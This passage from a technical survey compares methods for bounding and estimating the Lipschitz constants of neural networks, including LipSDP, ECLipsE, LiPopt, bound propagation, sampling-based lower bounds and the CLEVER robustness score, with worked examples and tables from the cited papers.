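Even with exact norms, the product can far exceed $L$. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the product ranged from 100 to more than $10^{20}$ times $L$. One cause is misaligned layers, as in the network for $|x|$, and the paper gives small examples of several others.

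A dead unit is one that is off for every input. Their example is

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

Since $y$ is never negative, the second unit never receives a positive input, and $z$ is always 0. The true constant is 0, but the product bound is $10^6$.

Biases affect $L$ as well, but the product bound ignores them. Take a network with 100 hidden units in 50 pairs,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{50}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c_i)\big],\qquad b_i\le c_i .$$

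Each pair produces a ramp with slope 1 between $b_i$ and $c_i$ and is flat elsewhere. If all the ramps lie over the same interval, the slopes add up and $L=50$. If the ramps follow one another, $L=1$. If $b_i=c_i$ for every pair, the function is 0 everywhere and $L=0$. The weights are the same in all three cases, so the product bound is $10\times10=100$ in each. Kuang and colleagues prove that, with either ReLU or tanh, changing only the biases can move the true constant from 0 to a value proportional to the number of units.

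The third cause is the scale of individual units. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx)/c=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so the network

$$|x|=\tfrac1c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(cx)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

computes the same function for every $c$. Its layers have spectral norms $\sqrt{c^2+1}$ and $\sqrt{1/c^2+1}$, whose product is $c+1/c$. At $c=1$ the product bound is 2, and at $c=10$ it is 10.1. By choosing $c$ large enough, anyone can make the bound as large as they like without changing a single output.

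The same freedom can be used to lower the bound. Let $\Lambda_k$ be a diagonal matrix with one positive scale for each unit in layer $k$. Then

$$L\le\min_{\Lambda_1,\dots,\Lambda_{K-1}}\|W_K\Lambda_{K-1}\|_2\,\|\Lambda_{K-1}^{-1}W_{K-1}\Lambda_{K-2}\|_2\cdots\|\Lambda_1^{-1}W_1\|_2 ,$$

and a standard optimizer can search for good scales. The inequality also holds for activations such as tanh, although rescaling a tanh unit would change the function. In the formula for the Jacobian, a tanh layer appears as a diagonal matrix $D$ of slopes, and diagonal matrices commute, so $\Lambda^{-1}D\Lambda=D$ and the scales cancel. Rescaling has limits: for $|x|$ the best choice is $c=1$, which still gives 2 rather than 1.

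### SeqLip: measuring the misalignment

Scaman and Virmaux address misalignment directly with a method called SeqLip. They replace the slope of every unit with a free variable between 0 and 1, which can only increase the largest Jacobian norm. They then use the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix to split the Jacobian into one factor for each layer of activations, and maximize each factor separately. If the leading directions of successive layers were random and each matrix had one dominant singular value, every activation layer would reduce the bound by a factor of about $\pi$. With five linear layers, and so four activation layers, that would make the bound roughly 100 times smaller. Trained networks gain much less:

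| Network | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest slope found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 2 inputs | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 |
| 10 layers, 2 inputs | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| 10-layer convolutional network for handwritten digits | 4.5 million | 820,000 (greedy) | 107.8 |
| AlexNet | 36.2 million | 5.45 million (greedy) | Not reported |

When a network has only two inputs, a grid search finds nearly the steepest point. Compared with the slope there, the SeqLip bound for the second network was still about 144 times too high. The AlexNet product differs from Szegedy and colleagues' figure of 790,000 because the weights were different.

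The values marked "greedy" are not certified upper bounds. Maximizing a factor exactly requires trying every on/off pattern of a layer's units, which is feasible only up to about 20 units. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which may stop below the true maximum, and they keep only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix. The greedy value was within 1% of the exact one wherever they could compute both, but that does not guarantee the same accuracy for AlexNet.

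### LipSDP: a bound from the slopes of the activations

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtain certified bounds that are usually much tighter. Their method, LipSDP, uses a property of ReLU that the product bound leaves out. Suppose the input of a unit changes by $\Delta z$ and its output by $\Delta a$. The product bound relies only on the fact that $|\Delta a|\le|\Delta z|$, which would also hold for a function with slope −1. ReLU never decreases, so $\Delta a$ always lies between 0 and $\Delta z$, and therefore

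$$\Delta a\,(\Delta z-\Delta a)\ge 0 .$$

The same inequality holds for any activation whose slope stays between 0 and 1, including tanh and the sigmoid.

Now take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, and compare two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. The inputs of the hidden units differ by $\Delta z=W_1\Delta x$ and the network's output by $W_2\Delta a$. Give every unit $i$ a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$ and suppose that, for some number $\rho$, the inequality

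$$\rho\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W_2\Delta a\|^2\;\ge\;\sum_i 2\lambda_i\,\Delta a_i(\Delta z_i-\Delta a_i)$$

holds for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta a$. For changes that the network can produce, every term on the right is at least 0, so the left side is too. Hence $\|W_2\Delta a\|\le\sqrt\rho\,\|\Delta x\|$, and $\sqrt\rho$ is an upper bound on $L$.

The left side minus the right side is a quadratic expression in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta a$. It is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue, which mathematicians write as $\succeq 0$:

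$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho I & -W_1^\top T\\ -TW_1 & 2T-W_2^\top W_2\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0,\qquad T=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n).$$

The unknowns $\rho$ and $\lambda_i$ enter this matrix linearly. Finding the smallest $\rho$ that satisfies the condition is therefore a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem whose global optimum standard solvers can find in polynomial time.

For $|x|$, the first layer is $(1,-1)^\top$ and the second is $(1,1)$. With $\rho=\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, the matrix is

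$$\begin{bmatrix}1&-1&1\\-1&1&-1\\1&-1&1\end{bmatrix},$$

and the quadratic expression is $(\Delta x-\Delta a_1+\Delta a_2)^2$. A square is never negative, so the condition holds and the bound is $\sqrt\rho=1$, which is exactly $L$.

A second hidden layer adds another set of multipliers and another row and column of blocks:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho I & -W_1^\top T_1 & 0\\ -T_1W_1 & 2T_1 & -W_2^\top T_2\\ 0 & -T_2W_2 & 2T_2-W_3^\top W_3\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0 .$$

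Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that one choice of LipSDP's multipliers, the same for all units in a layer, gives the product bound. The optimum of LipSDP is therefore never worse than the product bound.

The matrix doesn't contain the biases, so the bound has to hold for every choice of them. This is why LipSDP gives 2 for the identity function written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. With a bias of 1 in each unit, both units are on near $x=0$ and the slope there is 2. For the network of 50 ramps, LipSDP returns 50 whatever the biases are. It also doesn't detect the dead unit, and returns $10^6$ for that network.

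#### One multiplier per unit, per layer or per pair

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per unit, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster but less accurate. It also cannot correct for badly scaled units. For $|x|$ with $c=10$, it gives 5.05, while LipSDP-Neuron still gives 1.

LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of units and was meant to be the most accurate version, but it is not a valid upper bound. It assumes that the slope inequality also holds for the difference between two units. Suppose the input of one ReLU unit rises from 0 to 1 and that of another rises from −1 to 0. Both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0. The difference between the changes is therefore 0 for the inputs and 1 for the outputs, so the inequality would require $1\times(0-1)\ge0$, which is false. *A Scalable Approach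 for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only diagonal multipliers, which avoid the published counterexamples.

Fazlyab and colleagues also concluded that their bounds for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, nearly equal the true constants. They based this on a comparison with the norm of $W_K\cdots W_1$, which they treat as a lower bound on $L$. That matrix is the Jacobian when every unit is on, so its norm can exceed $L$ if no input turns on every unit at once, as with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The comparison shows that no choice of multipliers could have improved the bounds much, but not that the bounds were close to $L$.

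The main drawback of LipSDP is its running time, which rises steeply with the number of units. On a nine-core computer in 2019, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into groups of five layers, bounded each group and multiplied the bounds. The product is still a valid upper bound, but each split makes it somewhat looser. LipSDP-Neuron computed a bound this way for a network with 500 layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes.

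### ECLipsE: one layer at a time

ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, replaces the one large semidefinite program with a small one for each layer. The idea is to carry a matrix $M_k$ through the network that describes how far the signal can have moved on reaching layer $k$. If $\Delta a_{k-1}$ is the change in the signal that enters layer $k$, the matrix satisfies

$$\Delta a_{k-1}^\top M_k\,\Delta a_{k-1}\le\|\Delta x\|^2 .$$

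At the input the signal is $x$ itself, so $M_1$ is the identity matrix. Once the multipliers $T_k$ of layer $k$ have been chosen, the slope inequality gives the next matrix,

$$M_{k+1}=2T_k-T_kW_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top T_k .$$

After the last hidden layer, $L$ is at most the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W_KM_K^{-1}W_K^\top$. This is the large LipSDP condition with its blocks eliminated one at a time, so any multipliers that keep every $M_k$ positive definite give a valid bound.

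ECLipsE chooses $T_k$ by solving a small semidefinite program that finds the multipliers best suited to the next weight matrix, without considering later layers. With one hidden layer there are no later layers to consider, so the bound equals LipSDP's, but with more hidden layers it may be looser. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, describe ECLipsE's bounds as nearly as tight as LipSDP's in practice. ECLipsE's running time grows in proportion to depth, while its memory use does not grow with depth.

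A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, solves no semidefinite programs. It gives all units in a layer the same multiplier, $1/\sigma_{\max}(W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top)$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the spectral norm. Syed and Hu show that this rule is not always the best. Any multiplier $c/\sigma_{\max}(W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top)$ with $0<c<2$ gives a valid bound, and ECLipsE-Fast uses $c=1$. For $|x|$ the bound is $\sqrt{2/c}$, so $c=1$ gives 1.41, and values of $c$ close to 2 give bounds close to 1. Syed and Hu derive further rules, some of which replace the spectral norm with sums along the rows of the matrix. Nobody can tell in advance which rule will give the smallest bound for a given network, but all of them are valid and take little compute, so a user can compute several bounds and keep the smallest.

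The table compares the methods on networks small enough to work out by hand.

| Method | $\lvert x\rvert$ | $\lvert x\rvert$ with one unit rescaled by 10 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product bound | 2 | 10.1 | 2 |
| Product bound, best rescaling | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 7.14 | 2 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 1 | 5.05 | 2 |
| LipSDP-Neuron or ECLipsE | 1 | 1 | 2 |

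### Accuracy and time on a trained network

Kuang and colleagues compared three of these bounds on a ReLU network with three layers of width 100, trained on MNIST:

| Method | Upper bound on $L$ | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | Not reported |
| Product bound, best rescaling found | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

LipSDP was expected to take several times longer than ECLipsE. Lowering the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from 26.78 to 17.88 enlarges every certified radius by 50%, so the radius for an image with a margin of 5 grows from 0.132 to 0.198. Rescaling alone achieves 54% of this reduction in the bound in about a ninth of the time. For networks trained with an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, Kuang and colleagues report that the gap between the rescaled product and the semidefinite methods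 almost disappears. They therefore argue for training with the product bound.

The improvement is small compared with the factors of 100 or more mentioned above. This network is shallow, and errors in the product bound multiply with depth. The network's exact constant is also unknown, so 17.88 may be well above it.

Memory often limits which methods are feasible for deeper networks. Wang and colleagues rank ECLipsE-Fast and its variants as needing the least time and memory, both almost independent of depth, but also as giving the loosest bounds. They rank EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP as a problem about eigenvalues, among the most accurate. The rewritten problem has the same optimum as LipSDP, but simple gradient-like steps can approach it with far less memory than a standard semidefinite solver.

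### LiPopt: polynomial optimisation

LipSDP bounds the Euclidean constant, and converting that bound to another norm can make it much looser. For a network with $n$ inputs and one output, the $\ell_\infty$ constant can be up to $\sqrt n$ times the Euclidean one, so for a 784-pixel image the converted bound is 28 times as large. *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) presents LiPopt, a method that bounds the $\ell_\infty$ constant directly.

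LiPopt treats the slope of each unit as a variable $s_i$ between 0 and 1, as SeqLip does. The gradient is then a polynomial in these variables. Adding variables for the direction of the input change turns the gradient's norm into the maximum of a polynomial $p$ over a cube. A number $\lambda$ is an upper bound on $p$ if $\lambda-p$ is never negative on the cube. One way to prove this is to write $\lambda-p$ as a sum of products of the factors $s_i$ and $1-s_i$ with non-negative coefficients.

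The method requires differentiable activations, which excludes ReLU. A smooth relative of $|x|$ is $\mathrm{softplus}(x)+\mathrm{softplus}(-x)$, where $\mathrm{softplus}(x)=\ln(1+e^x)$. Its slope is $s_1-s_2$, and the identity

$$1-(s_1-s_2)=(1-s_1)+s_2$$

proves that the slope never exceeds 1, because both terms on the right are non-negative.

For larger networks, a linear program finds the weights and the smallest $\lambda$. Allowing products of more factors gives bounds that never get worse and converge to the maximum of $p$ over the cube. That maximum may still exceed $L$, because some combinations of slopes may not occur for any input. The programs also become very large. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 units, products of up to two factors require about 1.5 million weights, and products of up to three require about 930 million. Latorre and colleagues reduce these numbers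 by grouping only connected units, which helps most with convolutions and with networks that have had most of their connections removed.

### Local constants by bound propagation

In their basic form, all the methods so far bound the global constant and allow each unit any slope from 0 to 1. Within a small ball around a particular image, however, many units stay on or stay off. Suppose a ReLU unit's input is 3 at the centre of a ball of radius 0.1, and the part of the network before the unit has a Lipschitz constant of at most 20. The input then changes by at most 2 within the ball, so it stays between 1 and 5 and the unit's slope is exactly 1. If the same calculation shows that the input stays negative, the slope is exactly 0.

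Bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer, using each layer's ranges to compute the next layer's. Biases now affect the result, because they determine where a unit's input lies relative to zero. For inputs between 2 and 4, the method finds that the first unit of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is on and the second is off, so it returns the correct slope of 1 instead of 2. It also detects the dead unit in the example with the bound of $10^6$, because its range for $y$ contains no negative values.

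The simplest version stores a separate interval for each unit, which encloses the possible signals in a box. This makes the bound looser than necessary when the original region is a Euclidean ball. In two dimensions, the difference $x_1-x_2$ can change from its value at the centre by at most $\sqrt2$ within a circle of radius 1, but by up to 2 within the square around it. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), which computes bounds on a network's outputs, works through a similar three-layer example and obtains a bound tighter by exactly $\sqrt2$ by tracking Euclidean distances. The potential looseness grows with dimension. For 784 pixels, the corners of the box are 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

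*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) combines the two approaches. It generalizes ECLipsE so that each unit can have its own range of slopes, and at each layer it uses the bounds found so far to narrow these ranges. The amount of computation still grows in proportion to depth. In the paper's experiments, the local bounds were significantly tighter than global ones. As the region shrank around a point, they approached the norm of the Jacobian at that point, which is the smallest possible valid bound there.

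For large regions, nearly every unit can switch and the advantage disappears. The size of the region also limits the certificate. If a local bound $L_R$ holds in a ball of radius $R$ around an image with margin $M$, the certified radius is

$$r=\min\!\left(R,\;\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L_R}\right),$$

since the bound says nothing about inputs outside the ball. A larger $R$ raises the first term but usually also raises $L_R$, which lowers the second, so finding the best radius means trying several sizes for each image.

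## Lower bounds and estimates from sampled points and attacks

An upper bound calculated from the weights may be close to $L$ or many times too large, and the calculation rarely shows which. Running the network on actual inputs gives lower bounds, which narrow the range of possible values of $L$. For example, if the upper bound is 20 and the network magnifies the difference between two images by 16, the upper bound is at most 25% too high. If the largest observed magnification is only 0.2, $L$ could be anywhere between 0.2 and 20.

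### Gradients, pairs and searches

The simplest measurement is to compute the Jacobian at every input in a sample and record the largest operator norm. For a network with one output, this is the largest gradient norm. Another option is to take pairs of inputs and record the largest value of the ratio

$$\rho(x,y)=\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}.$$

An attack can also search for a steep pair, by starting from two points and moving them in gradient steps that raise $\rho$.

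All of these numbers are lower bounds on $L$, because $L$ is the supremum both of $\rho$ over all pairs and of the Jacobian norm over all inputs. The bound from a pair holds however the search found it.

Extra points, restarts or gradient steps can't lower the largest ratio found so far. A gradient step may lower the current ratio, so the program has to store the largest value instead of returning the last one.

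Two kinds of numerical error can push a measured value above $L$. Software may return a wrong derivative at a ReLU kink. Ratios avoid this error because they use only the network's outputs, but rounding makes them inaccurate when the two points are very close. In single precision, adjacent numbers near 10 are about $10^{-6}$ apart. If two inputs are $10^{-5}$ apart, one rounding step in the output changes the ratio by about 0.1.

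For the same sample, gradient norms usually give a tighter lower bound than ratios between pairs of points. The ratio for a pair is at most the average Jacobian norm along the line between the two points, so it can't exceed the largest norm on that line. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares the two bounds on a network trained on MNIST1D, a small relative of MNIST with 40 numbers per example. Late in training, the largest Jacobian norm over the training set was 19.4, while the largest ratio between training examples was 8.8. The ratio bound also required comparing about 8 million pairs, while the gradient bound needed only 4,000 Jacobian norms, one per example.

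### Projected gradient ascent on the ratio

A search for the steepest pair works as follows:

1. Draw two different points $x$ and $y$ from the region of interest, such as a ball around an image.
2. Compute $\rho(x,y)$ and store it if it is the highest value so far.
3. Use backpropagation to find the derivatives of $\rho$ with respect to $x$ and $y$.
4. Move each point a small step in the direction of its derivative.
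5. If a point has left the region, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then restart from a new pair.

Let $v$ be the unit vector along $x-y$ and $u$ the unit vector along $f(x)-f(y)$. The derivatives in step 3 are

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial x}=\frac{J(x)^\top u-\rho\,v}{\|x-y\|},\qquad \frac{\partial\rho}{\partial y}=-\frac{J(y)^\top u-\rho\,v}{\|x-y\|}.$$

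If both points lie in a region where the network is linear with matrix $W$, these derivatives are zero only when $W^\top Wv=\rho^2v$, which means $v$ is a singular direction of $W$. The search therefore turns the pair towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, much as power iteration does.

Luo and colleagues check their constants for activation functions by running gradient ascent on the gradient norm itself, assuming that the function is twice differentiable. This method fails for ReLU networks. The gradient is constant wherever the activation pattern is constant, so the derivative of the gradient norm is zero there, and the norm jumps at the border between two patterns. A search at a point where the norm is 1 therefore has no slope to follow towards a neighbouring region where the norm is 50.

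The ratio doesn't have this problem if the two points lie in different regions. For example, $f(x)=x+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ has slope 1 below 0.5 and slope 3 above it. For the points 0 and 1 the ratio is 2, and moving the lower point up to 0.5 raises the ratio steadily to 3. But if both points start below 0.5, the ratio is 1 and its derivative is zero. A search can also use a smooth substitute for ReLU to choose its steps, and the bound is still valid as long as the final ratio is computed on the original network.

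### What a change of class implies

Most attacks on classifiers look for a change of class and don't try to maximize the ratio, but a successful one still gives a lower bound on $L$. The class of an input with margin $M$ can't change within the certified radius $M/(\sqrt2\,L)$. If a change of length $r$ flips the class, $r$ must be at least that large, and so

$$L\ge\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,r}.$$

For example, if an image has a margin of 10.2 and a change of length 0.07 flips its class, $L$ is at least 103, so any claimed upper bound below 103 is wrong.

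If all the scores are available, it is better to compute the ratio $\rho$ for the two inputs directly, because it is never smaller than $M/(\sqrt2\,r)$. The formula is useful when a paper reports only margins and attack distances. A flip alone doesn't show that the network is steep. If the margin is 0.01, a flip at distance 0.07 proves only that $L$ is at least 0.1.

### A steep stretch that random samples miss

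A network with three ReLU units can compute a function on $[0,1]$ whose slope is 1 everywhere except on a stretch of width 0.001, where it is 100. The function's Lipschitz constant is 100, but a random point has only a one in a thousand chance of falling in that stretch. The chance that $N$ random points all miss it is $0.999^N$, which is 0.37 for a thousand points and 0.007 for five thousand. If they all miss, every measured slope is exactly 1, and the estimate is a hundred times too low even though the samples agree.

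A search over pairs does much better here. If the two points lie on opposite sides of the stretch at a distance $D$, the ratio is

$$\rho=1+\frac{0.099}{D}.$$

The ratio is only 1.165 for the points 0.2 and 0.8, but it rises as the points move together. Gradient ascent therefore moves them inward from both sides until they enclose only the steep stretch and the ratio is 100. The steps have to shrink along the way, or the points will jump over the stretch. If the stretch is near the middle of the interval, about half of all random pairs start on opposite sides of it.

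This search also fails if the function is changed slightly, so that its slope is 100 on the first half of the stretch and −98 on the second half. The function then rises by 0.05 and falls by 0.049, a net rise of 0.001 over a width of 0.001, exactly as if the slope had been 1 throughout. Any two points on opposite sides of the stretch now have a ratio of 1, so the search has no increase in the ratio to follow.

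### High-dimensional inputs

Random sampling becomes less likely to find the steepest parts of a network as the input dimension grows. Suppose the steep region is a ball with half the radius of the ball being sampled. In one dimension, half the random points land in it. In ten dimensions, about one in a thousand does, and for a 784-pixel image the share is $2^{-784}$, or about $10^{-236}$.

Random samples may almost never land in a steep region, even a large one. For example, a network might become steep once the input has moved a tenth of the ball's radius in one particular direction. In two dimensions, 44% of random points in the ball have moved that far. For a colour image with 3,072 values, fewer than 2 in 100 million have, because a random displacement is spread over all the directions, with only a small component along each. An attack that steps in the right direction reaches the steep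 region after moving a tenth of the radius.

The same effect weakens ratios between random pairs. If a network with one output has gradient $g$ near an image, a short step in a random direction typically changes the output by $\|g\|/\sqrt n$ times the step's length, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For 3,072 inputs, this ratio is about 55 times lower than $\|g\|$, even where the network is linear. A single gradient computation gives the full norm $\|g\|$.

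Networks with random weights are an exception, because the gradient norm at a single point comes close to $L$. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study untrained networks with $n$ inputs, $H$ hidden layers and no biases. If the layers are wide enough, the Euclidean constant is of order $\sqrt{n\ln(eH)}$ with high probability. The gradient at any fixed point has norm of order $\sqrt n$. For ten hidden layers, the constant and the gradient norm differ by a factor of about 1.8, ignoring constants that don't depend on network size.

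This also depends on the norm. For the $\ell_1$ norm, the estimate from the gradient at one point is the gradient's largest entry in absolute value, which is between 3 and 4 for 784 inputs. The true constant is at least of order $\sqrt{784}=28$, because somewhere in the input space the network is much steeper along one pixel. Dirksen and colleagues prove this lower bound by analysing the ratio of output change to input distance for pairs of points.

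The result doesn't apply to trained networks. Khromov and Singh found that training raised the largest Jacobian norm of a 256-unit network 63-fold. Training can also create steep regions around particular examples, which there is no reason to expect in a network with random weights.

### Measurements on trained networks

Khromov and Singh studied image classifiers trained without special control of the Lipschitz constant. They computed the largest Jacobian norm over the training set, the average Jacobian norm and the product bound, often at several points during training.

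For ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, the product bound exceeded the largest Jacobian norm by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product bound was already of order $10^{27}$ before training. A certificate based on the product bound would be useless, but we can't tell from the gap alone where $L$ lies between the two numbers.

Khromov and Singh argue that it is much closer to the lower bound, at least on the training data and nearby inputs. Their clearest evidence comes from a network with only two inputs, trained on 45 points in three overlapping classes:

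| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest Jacobian norm at the 45 training points | 135.8 |
| Largest Jacobian norm at a million points covering the square | 144.2 |
| Product bound | 389.1 |

The estimate from the training points alone was within 6% of the value from the dense grid. Khromov and Singh explain that the function is steepest near the boundaries between classes, and in this example the training points lie close to those boundaries.

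Nobody can cover the input space of an image classifier this way. Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the largest Jacobian norms in ResNet18, a smaller network, and averaged them in pairs. The blended images had higher Jacobian norms than ordinary photographs, but less than twice as high. On MNIST1D, adding random noise to the examples made little difference to the maximum Jacobian norm.

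They also moved training images with a modified version of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, by a distance of up to 0.5. The networks were convolutional classifiers of different widths, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes:

| Width | Largest Jacobian norm, original images | Largest Jacobian norm, attacked images | Largest ratio between an image and its attacked version |
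|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.3 | 139.5 | 118.2 |
| 7 | 633.7 | 658.0 | 507.0 |
| 10 | 756.4 | 739.0 | 601.2 |
| 20 | 172.2 | 173.1 | 140.5 |
| 30 | 123.6 | 129.1 | 102.7 |
| 40 | 106.4 | 102.1 | 86.8 |

Attacking the images raised the largest Jacobian norm for three of the six networks, by at most 4.5%, and lowered it for the other three. It could fall only because the attacked column leaves out the original images, so a careful user would keep the higher of the two values. The ratios are all about 20% below the original Jacobian norms, as expected, because each ratio averages slopes over a distance.

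The loss on attacked test images rose sharply while the Jacobian norms hardly changed, which shows that attacked images are not necessarily steep points. The results are weaker evidence that no steep points exist, because an attack can raise the loss by moving steadily along a moderate slope. A search that directly maximized the ratio of output change to input change might have found steeper points.

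Smaller samples also tend to give lower estimates. For ResNet18, the largest Jacobian norm over all the ImageNet training images was about 279. Random subsets of 50,000 images gave 221 on average, which is 21% lower, and subsets of 200,000 gave 249. Khromov and Singh used subsets for ResNet50 because measuring the norm for every image at a single point in training would have taken almost as much computation as the entire training run. The 21% is the gap to the largest norm over the full training set, and the gap to $L$ may be much larger.

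Lower bounds of this kind are still useful for comparing networks. In the table above, the largest Jacobian norm rises to 756 at width 10 and then falls to 106 at width 40. The product bound and the test loss follow a similar pattern, peaking near the width where the network has about as many weights as there are training images. Inferring a trend in $L$ from the lower bound alone is risky, because the sample could miss a steep region that reverses the order. The inference is more plausible, though still unproved, when the upper bound moves the same way.

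### Maximum and average

Some papers use the name "empirical Lipschitz constant" for the average Jacobian norm over a sample instead of the maximum. The average is also a lower bound on $L$, since it can't exceed the maximum, but it doesn't approach $L$ as the sample grows. In the example with the steep stretch, the average slope converges to 1.099, while the maximum eventually reaches 100. Adding more points can also lower the average.

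An average describes how sensitive the network is on a typical input, which may be the right quantity for studying how well it handles new data, but a robustness guarantee depends on the worst case. Khromov and Singh point out that the average can be much smaller than the maximum and cannot by itself support claims about the Lipschitz constant.

### CLEVER: estimating the maximum from a sample

The largest sampled gradient almost certainly underestimates the Lipschitz constant. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) estimate by how much, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They call the resulting score CLEVER, for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness.

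The calculation for one image $x_0$ runs as follows:

1. Choose a rival class $j$ and form the gap $g(x)=F_y(x)-F_j(x)$, where $y$ is the predicted class.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius $R=5$ around $x_0$, compute the gradient norm of $g$ at each one, and keep only the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. This is a distribution with a highest possible value, and the fit includes an estimate $\hat a$ of that value.
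5. Use $\hat a$ as the local Lipschitz constant of $g$ and report the smaller of $g(x_0)/\hat a$ and $R$ as the score.

To get a score that covers every possible change of class, the user repeats the calculation for each rival class and takes the smallest result. The radius has no factor of $\sqrt2$ because $g$ has a single output.

Under the reverse Weibull distribution, the probability that a batch's maximum is at most $z$ is

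$$G(z)=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a-z}{b}\right)^{c}\right]\quad\text{for } z<a,$$

and 1 for $z\ge a$. The numbers $b$ and $c$ control the spread and shape. The reason for choosing this form is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the maximum of many independent samples, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution at all, that distribution belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. Gradient norms of a Lipschitz function are bounded, so Weng and colleagues conclude that the limit must be reverse Weibull.

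This argument has two gaps. First, the maxima of some bounded quantities approach the Gumbel family, which has no upper bound. Second, the gradient norm of a ReLU network takes only finitely many values, one for each activation pattern, so the maximum of enough samples equals the largest value and the theorem gives no distribution to fit. There are so many patterns that a histogram of real samples may still look smooth, but the formula is then an approximation with unknown error.

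Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between the observed and fitted distributions. For nearly every image, they found no significant mismatch. But they had fitted the distribution to the same 500 values, which makes a mismatch harder to detect. The test also covers only the gradient norms in the sample, while the estimate $\hat a$ concerns values beyond the sample.

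The fitted endpoint lies above every observed maximum, so $\hat a$ is higher than the valid lower bound from the same sample. However, $\hat a$ may be above or below the true local constant. CLEVER is therefore an estimate and bounds neither $L$ nor the safe radius.

#### Comparison with successful attacks

A correct certified radius cannot exceed the distance at which an attack has changed the class. Weng and colleagues compared their scores with the distances reached by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong search for small Euclidean changes. The table gives averages with the second most likely class as the target. The last column uses an older method that estimates the constant from slopes between random pairs of points.

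| Network | Attack distance | CLEVER score | Score from slopes between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.404 | 1.583 | 23.548 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 | 4.949 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 | 2.195 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 | Not reported |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.134 | Not reported |

In the first two rows, the average CLEVER score is higher than the average distance of successful attacks on the same images. At least some of those scores must therefore be too high, and the corresponding estimates of the local constant too low. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. On ResNet-50 and a third ImageNet network, MobileNet, this happened for at most 4% of images.

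Weng and colleagues regard the remaining cases as support for the score. These cases are consistent with it, but a score below the attack distance can still be too high, because a better attack might succeed at a distance shorter than the score.

The last column shows how inaccurate estimates from random pairs are in high dimensions. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the slopes between pairs give an estimated safe radius of 2.195, almost 12 times the distance at which the attack succeeded.

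In high dimensions, CLEVER also samples almost no points close to the original image. Fewer than one in ten trillion points drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball in 3,072 dimensions lie within 99% of the radius from the center. With $R=5$, practically all of the 512,000 gradients therefore come from images about 5 away from the original, whereas the attack on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network needed an average distance of 0.188.

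### Gradient masking

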